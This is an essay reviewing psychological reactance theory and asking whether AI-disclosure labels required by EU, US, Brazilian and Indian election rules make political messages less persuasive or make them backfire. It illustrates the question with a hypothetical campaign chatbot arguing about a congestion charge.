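# Whether Disclosure Rules for AI Political Messages Provoke Psychological Reactance

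## What psychological reactance is and when it arises

Psychological reactance is the motivation to restore a freedom that a person feels is threatened or lost. The American psychologist Jack Brehm set out the theory in 1966, in *A Theory of Psychological Reactance*, to explain why people under pressure to do or believe something sometimes do or believe the opposite. Rosenberg and Siegel (2018), in *A 50-year review of psychological reactance theory*, trace its spread from social psychology into clinical psychology and communication research. The theory is now relevant to election law because several countries have passed disclosure mandates, laws requiring a political text, image, video or conversation to carry a notice if an AI system wrote it, altered it or conducts it. Lawmakers want the notice to inform people, but Brehm's theory gives a reason to think it might also provoke reactance.

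Suppose a city is about to vote on a congestion charge, and a driver who opposes it gets a text message from the campaign in favour. The message contains a link to a chat window with the notice "You are talking to an AI" at the top. The chatbot asks how she gets to work, then argues politely, using figures, that the charge would leave her better off.

The notice could change the conversation's effect on the driver in three ways. With dampening, she still moves towards the campaign's view, but less than she would have without the notice. With a boomerang, she ends up more opposed to the charge than if she had never opened the link. With a sponsor penalty, her opinion of the campaign drops, which can happen alone or alongside either of the other outcomes. Only the boomerang matches what people usually mean when they warn that a label will "backfire", and it is the outcome that made Brehm's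 theory famous. But reactance can contribute to all three, and so can reactions that have nothing to do with freedom.

### From a freedom to its restoration

Bünzli, Dillard and colleagues (2025), in *When Visual Communication Backfires*, describe Brehm's theory as four components in causal order: a freedom, a threat to that freedom, reactance, and restoration. A person who never had the freedom in mind, or never felt it was threatened, is not showing reactance, however hostile their response looks.

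Something counts as a freedom if a person believes they can do it, even if they have no legal right to. Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues (2026) write in *Don't Tread on Me*, a handbook chapter on the theory, that people must be aware of the freedom and feel capable of exercising it. In persuasion, the freedom concerns opinion. Fransen, Smit and Verlegh (2015), in *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion*, divide it into the freedom to hold an attitude, to change it, and to avoid committing to any position. The driver can keep opposing the charge, come to support it, or decline to make up her mind before polling day. A chatbot that keeps asking which way she is leaning puts pressure on her freedom not to decide, even if it never offers an argument.

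A ban on a behaviour or an opinion eliminates a person's freedom, while an attempt at persuasion only threatens it by making it harder to exercise. Researchers use "freedom threat" to mean a person's perception that someone is trying to make their choice for them or limit their opinion. A chatbot could therefore manipulate someone without arousing reactance if the person didn't notice. Fransen and colleagues point out that people also often feel threatened by a message that agrees with them or serves their own interests.

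Reactance itself is the motivational state that follows. Brehm thought nobody could measure it directly. Researchers have since measured it as a mixture of anger and counterarguing (thinking of objections to a message while receiving it).

People then try to regain the freedom. The direct way is to do the forbidden thing. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of American college students who drank more after a rise in the drinking age from 18 to 21 made them too young to drink legally. When the freedom is one of opinion, people restore it directly by moving away from the position someone is pushing. They may also restore it indirectly, by watching or encouraging others who resist, or by rating whoever made the threat as less expert or less honest. The annoyed driver might forward the chat to a friend who likes criticizing such things, or decide that the people running the campaign are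 creepy, without changing her view of congestion charging. An experimenter who asked her only about the charge would miss her reactance.

Even strong reactance need not cause a boomerang, because the message's persuasive effect may be stronger. Suppose the chatbot's arguments alone would move the driver 6 points towards the charge on a 100-point scale. If the notice arouses enough reactance to push her back 2 points, she still ends up 4 points closer to the campaign's position. She would end up further away than she started only if reactance pushed her back more than 6 points. In *Attitude Change From an Implied Threat to Attitudinal Freedom* (1968), Sensenig and Brehm, who founded the theory of reactance, list reasons why attempts at influence seldom boomerang: the message may contain good information, the speaker may seem expert, and the listener may not care much about the issue. They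 presumed that reactance weakens persuasion more often than it reverses it.

### What makes reactance stronger

Jack Brehm, later joined by Sharon Brehm in the 1981 book *Psychological Reactance*, proposed that reactance is stronger when the threatened freedom is more important, when more freedoms (or a larger share of them) are threatened, and when the threat is greater. The evidence for these conditions is uneven.

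*The Effect of Implied Threats to Behavioural Freedoms* (Eyres, 1974), a thesis that reviews the early experiments, describes a 1962 study that bears on how the importance of a choice affects reactance. The experimenter let people choose between two tasks, telling some that the choice would reveal something about their personality and others that this was only a pilot study. A confederate posing as another participant then said, "I think we should both do task A." People who thought the choice was meaningful were somewhat more likely to pick the other task.

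A study of film choices tested whether reactance grows with the share of freedoms lost. Participants ranked six films. A few days later, the experimenter let them choose from either all six or only their top three, then announced that their second favourite had not arrived. Participants who had lost one option in three raised the missing film's ranking more often than those who had lost one in six. Rosenberg and colleagues call later research on this question sparse, and the one later test they name went against the prediction.

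Of the factors that affect reactance, the size of the threat has the strongest support. Communication researchers usually vary it through commanding wording such as "you must", and more severe threats arouse more reactance. A threat can also be physical. Stephen Worchel's encyclopedia entry *Reactance Theory* describes a 1977 experiment in which a barrier stood between two-year-olds and one of two toys. The children were more likely to go for the toy behind the barrier when the barrier was high and the toy within easy reach was different, so it was not an equal substitute.

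For political labels, the most important condition is perceived intent to persuade, which Rosenberg and colleagues list under the character of the threat. People tend to oppose a position more when they see that someone is trying to persuade them of it. An experiment that Russell Jones and Jack Brehm published in 1970 resembles the case of a labelled message, because a remark from a third party made a text's one-sidedness visible. Participants read a prosecutor's summary of a court case and judged the defendant's guilt. The experimenter told some of them beforehand that the case was not open and shut and that the writer had had access to all the facts. According to Eyres, the same one-sided summary persuaded these readers less than it persuaded readers who did not know that there was another side.

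People also differ in trait reactance, a lasting tendency to see threats to their freedom and bristle at them. Researchers usually measure it with the Hong Psychological Reactance Scale, on which people rate how far they agree with items such as "regulations trigger a sense of resistance in me". Rosenberg and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which a message describing COVID-19 vaccination as mandatory aroused more reactance than one describing it as voluntary, but only among people with high trait reactance. Averaging across all participants could have hidden this difference. Not all psychologists accept that reactance is a trait. Brehm himself, writing with Anca Miron in 2006, preferred to treat it as a passing state, and critics suspect that the scales may measure little more than general feeling.

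Political leanings raise a related difficulty. Bünzli and colleagues showed Swiss adults environmental posters, some with pushier images, such as an angry face instead of a happy one. Conservatives felt more threatened than liberals by every version, but the pushier images affected conservatives no more than liberals. All the posters urged people to cut carbon emissions, so some of the overall gap between the groups may reflect dislike of the cause. If conservatives report more threat after a labelled message, they may report just as much after the same message without the label. Studies therefore need to compare the two versions to find out what the label added.

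### An early test, and a failed repeat

In 1966 Brehm and John Sensenig asked people to make a series of choices between pairs of tasks, both for themselves and for an unseen partner. Notes supposedly from the partner either stated a preference or tried to take over the choice ("I think we should both do task I-A"). According to Psych Web's online textbook page *Psychological Reactance*, nearly 70% of participants went along with the mild note and under 40% with the pushy one. The experimenters had also predicted that people who expected more pushy notes would resist harder, but they did not.

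Two years after that study of choices, Sensenig and Brehm studied opinions in 99 women from introductory psychology classes at Duke University. Each woman believed that a partner in another room would decide which side both of them would defend in a set of five essays. The first topic was whether federal aid to church-run schools should end. Each woman then got a note assigning her the side she already favoured. The control group's note was polite and read "I'd prefer to agree with this if it's all right with you" (or "disagree", depending on her view). The other groups' note read "I've decided we will both agree with this." Some women who got this blunter note knew it would be the only one, while others expected the partner to dictate all five essays. Before writing anything, each woman marked her real opinion again on a 31-point scale.

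The control group moved 1.37 points further towards the side in the note. The women who expected one dictated essay moved 0.27 points away from it, which was not reliably different from the control group's change. Those who expected five moved 4.17 points away, a clear difference from the control group, because someone had ordered them to defend an opinion they already held.

All three groups rated the partner about equally likable, between 21 and 23 on another 31-point scale, and about equally competent. Opinion on the issue had shifted without measurably lowering the women's ratings of her. Perhaps changing their opinion had already restored their freedom, so they had no reason to resent her. Whatever the explanation, the result suggests that one outcome can't be reliably inferred from another.

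The experiment is striking, but its evidence is weaker than its fame suggests. Eyres objected that Sensenig and Brehm had overinterpreted their data, since they could not distinguish the effect of threatening one freedom from the control condition. The experiment also had no group that received no note. People who answer the same question twice tend to drift towards the middle of the scale, and in this design any such drift looked like resistance to the note. Drift should affect all the groups alike, so it cannot explain the gap between them. But a boomerang means ending up further from a position than one would have been without the message, which the 1968 design could not show.

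Eyres ran a partial replication that added a no-note group. One commanding note reliably moved people towards its position. When people expected more such notes, they moved so much less that Eyres could not distinguish the change from ordinary drift. This is strong dampening, but not a boomerang. The evidence is one thesis against one journal article, and neither study was large, but only Eyres's design could distinguish the two effects.

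### What the theory predicts for a labelled message

If the notice arouses reactance in the driver at her chat window, the effect should be larger on issues she cares about. Election campaigns tend to be fought over such issues, so results from shampoo advertisements may understate what happens in politics. The effect should also be larger when she already disagrees with the message, because it then attacks an opinion she wants to keep. Wood and Quinn (2003), in *Forewarned and forearmed*, likewise expect defensive resistance when a warning suggests that the coming appeal will challenge people's existing views. The Duke students show, however, that pressure can arouse reactance even without disagreement, so a campaign could in principle irritate its own supporters.

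How certain people feel may also affect reactance. In a 2021 study that Rosenberg and colleagues describe, people who felt safe and certain beforehand reacted most strongly to a controlling message, while people who felt uncertain reacted no more to it than to a supportive one. If this holds in elections, committed voters should show more reactance than undecided voters.

The effect should depend mainly on whether the notice makes pressure visible. An AI-identity label, such as the one in the driver's chat window, discloses only that AI made the message or that the reader is talking to an AI. That fact does not itself threaten anyone's freedom of opinion. To perceive a threat, the driver has to infer that a campaign that uses AI to talk to her must want something. An intent disclosure states outright that the message or chatbot is meant to change the reader's opinion. On Brehm's account,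 it should arouse more reactance than the AI-identity label, and an experiment that tests only one of them cannot settle what the other would do.

A notice can itself threaten freedom. Suppose an official notice stated a fact and also warned the driver not to let the chatbot sway her. The warning would threaten her freedom to change her mind, and reactance against it would push her *towards* the campaign's position. This follows from the theory as directly as the more familiar prediction does, so the claim that "labels cause reactance" is incomplete until someone specifies what people are reacting against.

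The notice might instead lower the threat. Fransen and colleagues report that communicators can prevent threats to freedom by emphasising that the choice belongs to the audience. A plain notice might have a similar effect without mentioning choice. Once the driver knows that she is talking to a machine, she has more control over the encounter, because she can interrupt the machine, ignore its questions or close the window without being rude.

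The courtroom experiment seems to count against this reading, because a remark that made readers better informed also made them more resistant. But readers learned from the remark only that another side existed, not what it was. An AI-identity label gives readers the fact it concerns, so it may leave them with less to resent. Whether they experience it that way has to be tested, and a drop in persuasion cannot settle the question, because a driver who feels fully in control may calmly give the chatbot's arguments less weight. Measuring freedom threat can distinguish the two readings. Compared with people who get the same message without the notice, people who see it should feel more threatened if it exposes pressure and less threatened if it returns control to them.

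### Persuasion knowledge and forewarning

The persuasion knowledge model, which the consumer researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed in 1994, offers an explanation for this calm discounting. Persuasion knowledge is what people know about which persuasion tactics exist, how they work and what the sender wants. People use it to recognise and cope with persuasion attempts. Most people know, for instance, that advertisers use puppies to appeal to emotion, and once they spot the tactic, they see the puppy differently. Fransen and colleagues link this knowledge mainly to a fear of being deceived, which they treat as a separate motive from the defence of freedom. The driver might distrust the chatbot's figures because she assumes that campaigns pick flattering ones, without feeling any pressure. Persuasion knowledge also grows with age and exposure. People have had only a few years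 to learn the habits of chatbots, compared with a lifetime for those of advertisers, so a notice that mentions AI may call up less of this knowledge than one that mentions a campaign.

Forewarning means telling people, before a message arrives, that it is coming, what it will argue, or that it is meant to persuade them. A notice at the top of a chat window is a forewarning if it announces the intent to persuade, and arguably a weak one if it only names the AI. Warnings can prompt people to counterargue in advance. Fransen and colleagues note that warnings work better when some time passes before the message, because people use that time to prepare objections, but the driver has only a second or two. Warnings do not always produce resistance. Wood and Quinn describe people who, warned of a highly persuasive appeal, shift towards it before hearing it, apparently because agreeing early hurts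 their self-esteem less than being persuaded later. Others move towards the middle to look open-minded. A driver who has read that chatbots are very good at changing minds could therefore soften on the congestion charge as soon as she sees the notice.

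## What disclosure rules require a political message to say

The notice above the driver's chat window, "You are talking to an AI", is close to the wording now expected under European law. Most disclosure rules for AI do not require telling voters that someone is trying to persuade them, though warnings about backlash often assume that they do. Perceived pressure arouses reactance, so judging a rule starts with the words it requires on the message.

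### The EU's AI Act

The disclosure duties in the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, have applied since 2 August 2026. The official text, on the European Commission's *Article 50* page, contains two duties that affect what voters see.

One duty under the EU AI Act falls on the "provider" of a system that talks to people, meaning whoever develops the system or puts it into service under their own name. The provider must design the system so that people learn they are interacting with an AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person.

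Article 50 prescribes no wording, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) suggest "You are interacting with an AI system" for a chat window and "This is an AI-powered assistant" for a voice call. Calling the chatbot an "assistant" is not enough, and neither is a line in the terms and conditions. One prominent notice before the conversation will usually do, although the system must also disclose that it is an AI whenever someone asks. The Commission expects repeated reminders in riskier settings, such as health advice, financial advice and AI companions. Its examples don't include political persuasion, so someone talking to a political chatbot would probably see the notice once, unless they asked.

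The Commission's guidelines limit the exception to cases where almost no doubt remains. General awareness that chatbots exist does not count, so a campaign could hardly argue that everyone recognises a chatbot by now. However, the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

The guidelines go further than the text of Article 50 for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks such as managing someone's correspondence. An agent should disclose both that it is artificial and whom it is acting for. If the congestion-charge campaign used an agent to text voters and handle their replies, the notice would have to name the campaign and state that the sender is an AI, which would leave voters little to infer about the motive.

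The other duty applies to "deployers", the people and organisations that use an AI system professionally. They must disclose deepfakes, which the Act defines as AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that resemble real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. One of the Commission's examples is a generated video of someone resembling a politician giving a speech. Deployers must also disclose deepfakes in obvious satire, but in a way that does not interfere with the humour.

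Deployers must also label AI-written text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, including politics, unless a human has reviewed the text and a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility for it. The review must cover the substance and include at least fact-checking, so correcting the spelling is not enough. A party can send out an AI-written leaflet unlabelled if a press officer has properly checked it and the party takes responsibility for it. An experiment that puts an AI label on a written policy argument may therefore be testing a notice that European campaigns can easily avoid.

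Other messages are exempt because of how they are sent or who makes them. The text rule does not cover private correspondence, so it may not cover a message that an AI writes separately for each voter. If the voter can reply to the AI, however, the duty to disclose an interactive system applies instead. People who make deepfakes in a purely personal capacity do not have to label them, even when they post them on social media, but volunteers working under a campaign's authority do.

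A voluntary code sets out what labels on deepfakes and text should look like. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* page describes an optional EU icon in three variants. According to PPC Land (2026), a trade publication on digital advertising, the code requires only the capital letters "AI" and encourages adding "GENERATED" or "MODIFIED". From the letters "AI" alone, viewers can't tell whether AI invented a candidate's speech or only changed the background. The Commission's user tests found that the icon worked better with a word such as "modified" beside it.

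The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment to the AI Act, delayed one part of Article 50. It gave companies whose generative systems were on the market before 2 August until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to their output. Voters cannot see those marks, and the delay did not apply to chatbot notices or to labels on deepfakes and text. Anyone who breaks the rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or, for companies, 3% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher.

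### The EU's rules on political advertising

A separate law, Regulation (EU) 2024/900, covers political advertisements whether or not AI had any part in them. It has applied in full since 10 October 2025, according to the European Commission's *Transparency and targeting of political advertising* page. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1410 of 9 July 2025* (2025) sets out what publishers must put on each advertisement:

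- a statement that it is a political advertisement
- the identity of the sponsor and of anyone who ultimately controls the sponsor
- the election, referendum or legislative process it concerns, if there is one
- a statement that the advertiser used targeting or ad-delivery techniques, if so
- a transparency notice with further details, or directions to it

A video must show the label throughout or fill the screen with it for at least three seconds. If the video uses the full-screen option, the political-advertisement statement, the sponsor's name and the link must still stay visible for the whole video. A speaker must read an audio label in a formal tone with no background sounds. The label must stay on the advertisement when people share it.

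None of these items states that the advertisement aims to change anyone's vote, although that aim is part of the legal definition. Under the regulation's introductory recitals, reproduced in Europalov's *Europaparlaments- og rådsforordning (EU) 2024/900 av 13. mars 2024*, a message counts as political advertising if it is "liable and designed to influence" an election, voting behaviour or a legislative process. That purpose must be evident from factors such as the message's sponsor, content, timing and audience. Advertising by or for a political actor, such as a party, also counts unless it is purely private or commercial. An Coimisiún Toghcháin, Ireland's electoral commission, tells advertisers that the rules apply to political actors at any time, not only during campaigns.

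A voter who sees "political advertisement" and a party's name can easily infer the message's aim. The statement about targeting could matter more for reactance, because voters learn from it that someone used data to decide who should see the message, and they might well feel singled out. The regulation's wording cannot settle whether people read the statement or whether it bothers them, so those questions need empirical evidence.

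The driver might never see this label. The regulation's labelling duties concern advertising services, which are normally paid, and according to the recitals, an organisation's in-house work is relevant only to the chapter on targeting. If the campaign built its own chatbot and ran it on its own website, she would probably see the AI notice but not the political one. On some large platforms she would see no paid political advertisements. Euronews (2025) reports that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced that it would stop political advertising in the EU, citing "unworkable requirements".

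### State and federal rules in the United States

American rules on AI in campaigns come mainly from the states. By the end of 2025, 28 states had laws on deceptive AI content in elections. Minnesota and Texas ban certain deepfakes, but most of the others allow them with a label, and the required labels vary widely.

California's AB 2355, passed in 2024, requires political committees to put a plain AI-identity label, "Ad generated or substantially altered using artificial intelligence", on advertisements with images, audio or video that AI made or substantially altered.

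The label in Washington State's 2023 law on synthetic media reads "This video has been manipulated", with "image" or "audio" substituted as needed. It applies to realistic but false depictions of a person in election advertising and does not mention AI. Michigan's 2023 legislation requires political advertisements made wholly or substantially with AI to disclose that fact. It also prohibits certain deceptive deepfakes in the 90 days before an election unless they carry a disclaimer that someone manipulated the material and that it shows speech or conduct that never happened.

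Viewers could interpret the labels "artificial intelligence" and "manipulated" very differently. "Artificial intelligence" describes a tool that a campaign may have used to make an honest illustration, while "manipulated" suggests that someone tampered with the evidence. People who reject a message labeled "manipulated" may simply believe the label and discount what they saw, without feeling that their freedom is threatened.

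Florida's 2024 law requires a label when generative AI content in a political message appears to show a real person doing something that did not happen, but only if its maker intended to injure a candidate or deceive people about a ballot issue. The required notice is "Created in whole or in part with the use of generative artificial intelligence (AI)", with no mention of the intent that triggers the requirement.

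California's bot disclosure law, in force since July 2019, forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to deceive them and influence their vote or sell them something. Operators can avoid liability by disclosing that the account is a bot, but they don't have to disclose that its purpose is to influence votes.

Federal proposals have followed the same pattern. In 2024, Senators Amy Klobuchar and Lisa Murkowski introduced the AI Transparency in Elections Act, which would have required a statement on political advertisements whose images, audio or video were generated or substantially altered by AI. A Senate committee approved the bill, but it expired when that Congress ended in January 2025. The Federal Communications Commission proposed in July 2024 that broadcasters announce when a political advertisement contains AI-generated content, but did not adopt the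 rule before that year's election. The Federal Election Commission declined in September 2024 to write a new rule for AI, reasoning that its existing ban on fraudulent misrepresentation applies regardless of the technology used.

Federal law already requires many political advertisements to disclose who paid for them. Since the Bipartisan Campaign Reform Act of 2002, federal candidates have also had to state in their own radio and television advertisements that they approve the message. An American voter may therefore see an AI label on an advertisement that already names its sponsor. In an experiment that uses such an advertisement, the label adds less information about motive than it would on an anonymous text.

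### Brazil and India

Brazil's Superior Electoral Court, which writes the country's campaign rules, adopted a resolution on AI in February 2024. Campaigns that use synthetic content must state prominently that it is fabricated or manipulated and name the technology used. The resolution exempts routine edits such as improving picture or sound quality. It applies the same duty to chatbots and avatars that communicate with voters, and it forbids them from simulating a conversation with the candidate or any other real person. A Brazilian version of the congestion-charge chatbot would need a notice and could not speak as the mayor.

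In an October 2025 advisory, the Election Commission of India asked for labels such as "AI-Generated", "Digitally Enhanced" or "Synthetic Content" on campaign material made or altered with AI. The label has to cover at least 10% of the visible area, or the first 10% of an audio clip. The Commission also asked for the name of the entity responsible, either in the caption, where voters would see it, or in the metadata, where almost nobody would.

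### What the labels announce

Sorting the rules by the information they give voters cuts across national borders and separates some rules within the same country.

| What the label announces | Rule | Required or suggested wording | Who must show it, and on what |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI was used | EU AI Act, interactive systems | "You are interacting with an AI system" (suggested) | Providers, on systems that talk to people, unless the AI is obvious |
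| AI was used | EU AI Act, deepfakes and text | "AI", optionally with "GENERATED" or "MODIFIED" (under the voluntary code) | Deployers, on deepfakes and on public-interest text without human review and editorial responsibility |
| AI was used | California AB 2355 | "Ad generated or substantially altered using artificial intelligence" | Political committees, on AI-made or substantially altered images, audio and video |
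| AI was used | Florida | "Created in whole or in part with the use of generative artificial intelligence (AI)" | Political advertisers, on false depictions meant to injure or deceive |
| AI was used, and by whom | India | "AI-Generated" or similar, plus the responsible entity's name | Parties and candidates, on AI-made or altered campaign material |
| Content is manipulated or false | Washington State | "This video has been manipulated" | Sponsors of election advertising, on realistic false depictions of a person |
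| Content is manipulated or false | Brazil | That content is fabricated or manipulated, and with what technology | Campaigns, on synthetic content; routine quality edits exempt |
| Who paid | EU Regulation 2024/900 | That it is a political advertisement, and its sponsor | Publishers, on political advertisements; in-house work largely exempt |
| The aim is to persuade | None of the rules above | None | None |

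Voters may still learn of the intent to persuade, even though the last row is empty. The EU's political-advertising label comes close to disclosing it, as does an agent that names the campaign it works for. But voters must still infer "this party wants to change my mind" from "a party paid for this". That inference is easy with an advertisement but harder with a chatbot that opens by asking about someone's commute.

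The premise that disclosure rules make a message announce its persuasive intent is therefore mostly wrong for AI rules and half right for advertising rules. Article 50 leaves other disclosure duties in place, so a paid political deepfake in the EU needs the AI label, the political-advertisement label and the sponsor's name. Experiments on explicit warnings may be more relevant to messages with both labels than to those with an "AI-generated" label alone. A study that tests only the AI label would miss any effect of the combination.

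### What lawmakers want from disclosure

The disclosure rules have several stated purposes, and a label can serve one while failing another. For Article 50, the European Commission lists reducing deception, impersonation and "manipulation at scale", helping people make informed decisions, and protecting trust in the information they encounter. For chatbots, it adds that people should avoid overreliance and trust the system as much as it deserves. The recitals of Regulation 2024/900 focus more on the sender. Under them, voters should be able to recognise a political advertisement, know on whose behalf it appears, and understand how and why they were targeted. The recitals also mention countering information manipulation and foreign interference.

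If disclosure rules are meant to prevent deception, they should be judged by whether people hold fewer false beliefs about what they saw. Viewers of a fabricated speech should conclude that the politician never gave it. The driver only needs to know that she is talking to a machine. How much the chatbot changes her opinion is a separate question, because a machine can make a sound argument.

Informing voters is a broader aim, and it doesn't require a notice to make a message more or less persuasive. Suppose the chatbot moves people 6 points towards the congestion charge without a notice and 4 points with one. The smaller effect could be a success if people who saw the notice checked the figures and found that they made the charge look better than it was, or a failure if the figures were accurate and people discounted them merely because a machine had supplied them. A label that lowers trust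 by the same amount everywhere does not match people's trust to how reliable a system is.

Neither EU law aims to make honest persuasion less effective, and the recitals to Regulation 2024/900 state that it should not affect the content of political advertisements. Critics who treat a drop in persuasion as proof that a label has failed are applying a standard that lawmakers did not set. So are supporters who want AI to have less influence on elections and treat the same drop as proof that the label works.

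A sponsor penalty is harder to classify. If an advertising rule is meant to show voters who is behind a message, a voter who thinks less of a campaign after learning that it paid for a misleading advertisement is using the label reasonably. The penalty seems less reasonable if a campaign loses support for honestly labelling a harmless AI illustration while a rival hides the same practice. A boomerang would be hard to defend under any of these purposes. If the notice annoys the driver so much that she turns further against the charge, she has learned that the speaker is a machine, but her new opinion comes more from irritation than from anything she knows about congestion.

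## How to tell reactance from other reasons for rejecting a message

If the notice leaves the driver less convinced by the chatbot, irritation is only one possible cause. She may trust machines less than people, or she may have checked the figures more carefully and found a mistake. An experimenter who recorded only her opinion could not tell these causes apart.

For many years, researchers overlooked the problem of telling reactance from other reasons for rejecting a message. Brehm thought nobody could measure reactance directly, so they inferred it from what people did after a message, such as disparaging the speaker or taking the opposite position. Reynolds-Tylus (2019), in *Psychological Reactance and Persuasive Health Communication*, criticises the habit of citing reactance whenever an appeal failed. That reasoning is circular, because the failed appeal is the only evidence for the reactance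 that supposedly explains it.

Reactance can also occur without the message backfiring. Messages about the scientific consensus on climate change may arouse reactance in conservatives, but *Climate Change Consensus Messages May Cause Reactance in Conservatives* (Rode, Dent and Ditto, 2022) found no evidence across the studies it combined that such messages backfire.

### Five explanations for a weaker message

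If reactance is the cause, the notice makes the driver feel that the campaign wants to make up her mind for her, so she gets angry and argues back. Her ratings of freedom threat, anger and counterarguing should all be higher than if she had read the same message without the notice, especially if she already opposes the charge and cares about it.

A person using persuasion knowledge notices the attempt to persuade her and examines the claims calmly. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) measured this recognition in an experiment with a political chatbot, using items such as "My conversation partner was trying to influence my opinion on the policy." Counterarguing may rise with both persuasion knowledge and reactance, so researchers can tell them apart by measuring anger and perceived threat to freedom instead.

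Distrust of AI as a source can lead people to reject a message even when it isn't meant to persuade them. A reader who believes that chatbots make things up will discount a bus timetable from one as readily as an argument. She may not counterargue either, since she can dismiss the information without thinking of an objection. Researchers can detect this distrust by giving other people the identical text under a human's name and seeing whether it persuades them more.

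Some people may believe the chatbot and still think that machines should not campaign. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, call the resulting bad impression an "AI penalty". In their account, reactance is a response to what a message is trying to do, whereas the AI penalty depends on who delivers it. A human canvasser may hold real convictions and is socially accountable for what they say, but neither is true of a machine. People with this objection are likely to agree with statements such as "This kind of outreach is not how campaigns should operate", and they may think less of the campaign without changing their minds about the charge.

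However, the two patterns overlap. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch expect AI outreach to raise freedom threat somewhat even when it only informs, because people may feel that a machine is interfering with their freedom to form opinions. A small rise in freedom threat after an AI-identity label could therefore reflect either reactance or an objection to machines. Their experiment helps distinguish the two because it varied the speaker (human or AI) and the aim (to inform or to persuade) independently. Reactance should depend mainly on the aim, and the objection to machines on the speaker.

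Finally, a notice may make people read more closely. Close readers will notice the flaws in a weak argument from the chatbot, but a strong argument should persuade them at least as much as it would without the notice. An experimenter can test this by writing a strong and a weak version of the message, because reactance should make people resist both.

| Explanation | Freedom threat | Anger | Counterarguing | Distinguishing sign |
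|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactance | Rises | Rises | Rises | Stronger when the notice exposes an attempt to persuade, especially among opponents |
| Persuasion knowledge | Little change | Little change | Often rises | People recognise the attempt and its tactics |
| Distrust of AI as a source | Little change | Little change | May not rise | The same text persuades more under a human's name |
| Objection to machines campaigning | May rise a little | May rise | May not rise | Lower approval of the method and the campaign |
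| Closer attention to weak arguments | Little change | Little change | Rises against weak arguments | Strong arguments persuade as well as before |

Real people will often fit more than one row. The driver could both distrust the figures and resent the pressure, so an experiment can usually establish only which explanation accounts for most of the drop.

### How reactance became measurable

The communication researchers James Dillard and Lijiang Shen challenged Brehm's view in *On the Nature of Reactance and Its Role in Persuasive Health Communication* (2005). They ran two experiments, one on flossing and one on student drinking, with more and less threatening versions of each message. Then they compared four models of what happens between feeling threatened and forming an attitude:

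- People counterargue, and anger plays no part.
- People get angry, and counterarguing plays no part.
- People do both, and each has its own separate effect on attitude.
- Anger and counterarguing are signs of a single underlying state, so nobody can separate their effects.

The last of these, the intertwined model, fitted the data best for both topics. Anger and negative thoughts contributed about equally to it.

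Reynolds-Tylus describes measures of anger and counterarguing. For anger, participants rated from 0 to 4 how angry, irritated, annoyed and aggravated the message made them feel. For counterarguing, they wrote down whatever had been on their minds while reading. Research assistants split these notes into separate thoughts, removed statements of feeling and anything irrelevant to the message, and coded the rest as supportive, neutral or negative. The counterarguing score was the number of negative thoughts.

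Dillard and Shen measured freedom threat separately. Their four items asked whether people felt the message endangered their freedom of choice, tried to decide for them, manipulated them or pressured them. Hachaturyan, Adam and colleagues (2021) used the same four items in *Reactance to Social Authority in a Sugar Reduction Informational Video*.

Thought-listing takes a lot of work, and the results can be hard to interpret. A participant who writes "Is this claim true?" might be objecting or just wondering. Some researchers therefore ask participants to code their own thoughts, and others use rating scales. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's scale includes the item "I argued against my conversation partner's points in my head." When Reynolds-Tylus reviewed the field in 2019, nobody had systematically checked whether such ratings were as valid as listed thoughts.

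In 2013 Stephen Rains combined 20 studies with 4,942 participants in a meta-analysis. He compared Dillard and Shen's four models and a fifth that he and Monique Turner had proposed in 2007, in which people first get angry and then think of counterarguments. The intertwined model again fit the data best, and most communication researchers have since treated anger and counterarguing as two signs of one state.

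### What the scales leave open

Rains's data support the intertwined model less clearly than they first appeared to. Matarazzo and Diamantopoulos (2023), in *Applying reactance theory to study consumer responses to COVID restrictions*, reanalysed the data and confirmed that the model fitted better than the four alternatives Rains had tested. But they also tested two models that Rains had left out, which treat anger and counterarguing as separate responses. In one, anger leads to counterarguing, and in the other, counterarguing leads to anger. Both fitted the data almost perfectly, and when one of them was formally compared with the intertwined model, the test could not distinguish the two.

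In Rains's data, anger and counterarguing had a correlation of 0.31, so differences in anger account for about a tenth of the variance in counterarguing, and plenty of people do one without the other. Hachaturyan and colleagues averaged the anger and negative-thought items into a single reactance score, as the intertwined model permits. This is risky in a study of labels, because a notice that made people counterargue calmly would raise the average, and a reader would mistake persuasion knowledge for reactance.

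Matarazzo and Diamantopoulos also found that the intertwined model has the same statistical form whether attitude is a result of reactance or a third sign of it, alongside anger and counterarguing. If researchers treat attitude as a sign, a drop in persuasion becomes part of the measurement of reactance, and the old circular reasoning returns. Researchers cannot test the model with anger and counterarguing alone, because the two measures give them only three numbers (two variances and the covariance) and the model has four unknowns.

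It is also unclear whether the scales measure a motivation. Schumpe and Leander (2025) point out in *Rebels for a Reason* that the scales record thoughts and feelings, so it remains largely an assumption that reactance is a motivation. They add that reactance may draw people's attention to information that helps them defy a message. An experimenter could look for this by offering everyone links to both campaigns' websites after the chat and recording which they open. Researchers at LMU Munich, who are developing an alternative to the intertwined model, also count withdrawing from the message as a possible result of reactance. An experiment cannot detect withdrawal if it makes everyone finish the chat.

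The most damaging objection to inferring reactance from anger and negative thoughts is that messages that threaten nobody's freedom can provoke them too. *The Intertwined Model of Reactance for Resistance and Persuasive Boomerang* describes an experiment in which personal insults and poor arguments produced the same combination as a freedom threat did. The insult caused a boomerang, while the freedom threat and the poor argument caused only resistance. So even a boomerang accompanied by anger and counterarguing does not prove reactance. A voter might turn against a campaign's policy because she finds it insulting that the campaign sent a machine to talk to her.

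Defenders of the scales reply that researchers should also measure freedom threat and treat it as the necessary first step, because, as Reynolds-Tylus notes, a reader can get annoyed at a message over bad grammar or an ugly font. If an insult makes people angry without making them feel that someone is trying to choose for them, the extra measure should distinguish that anger from reactance.

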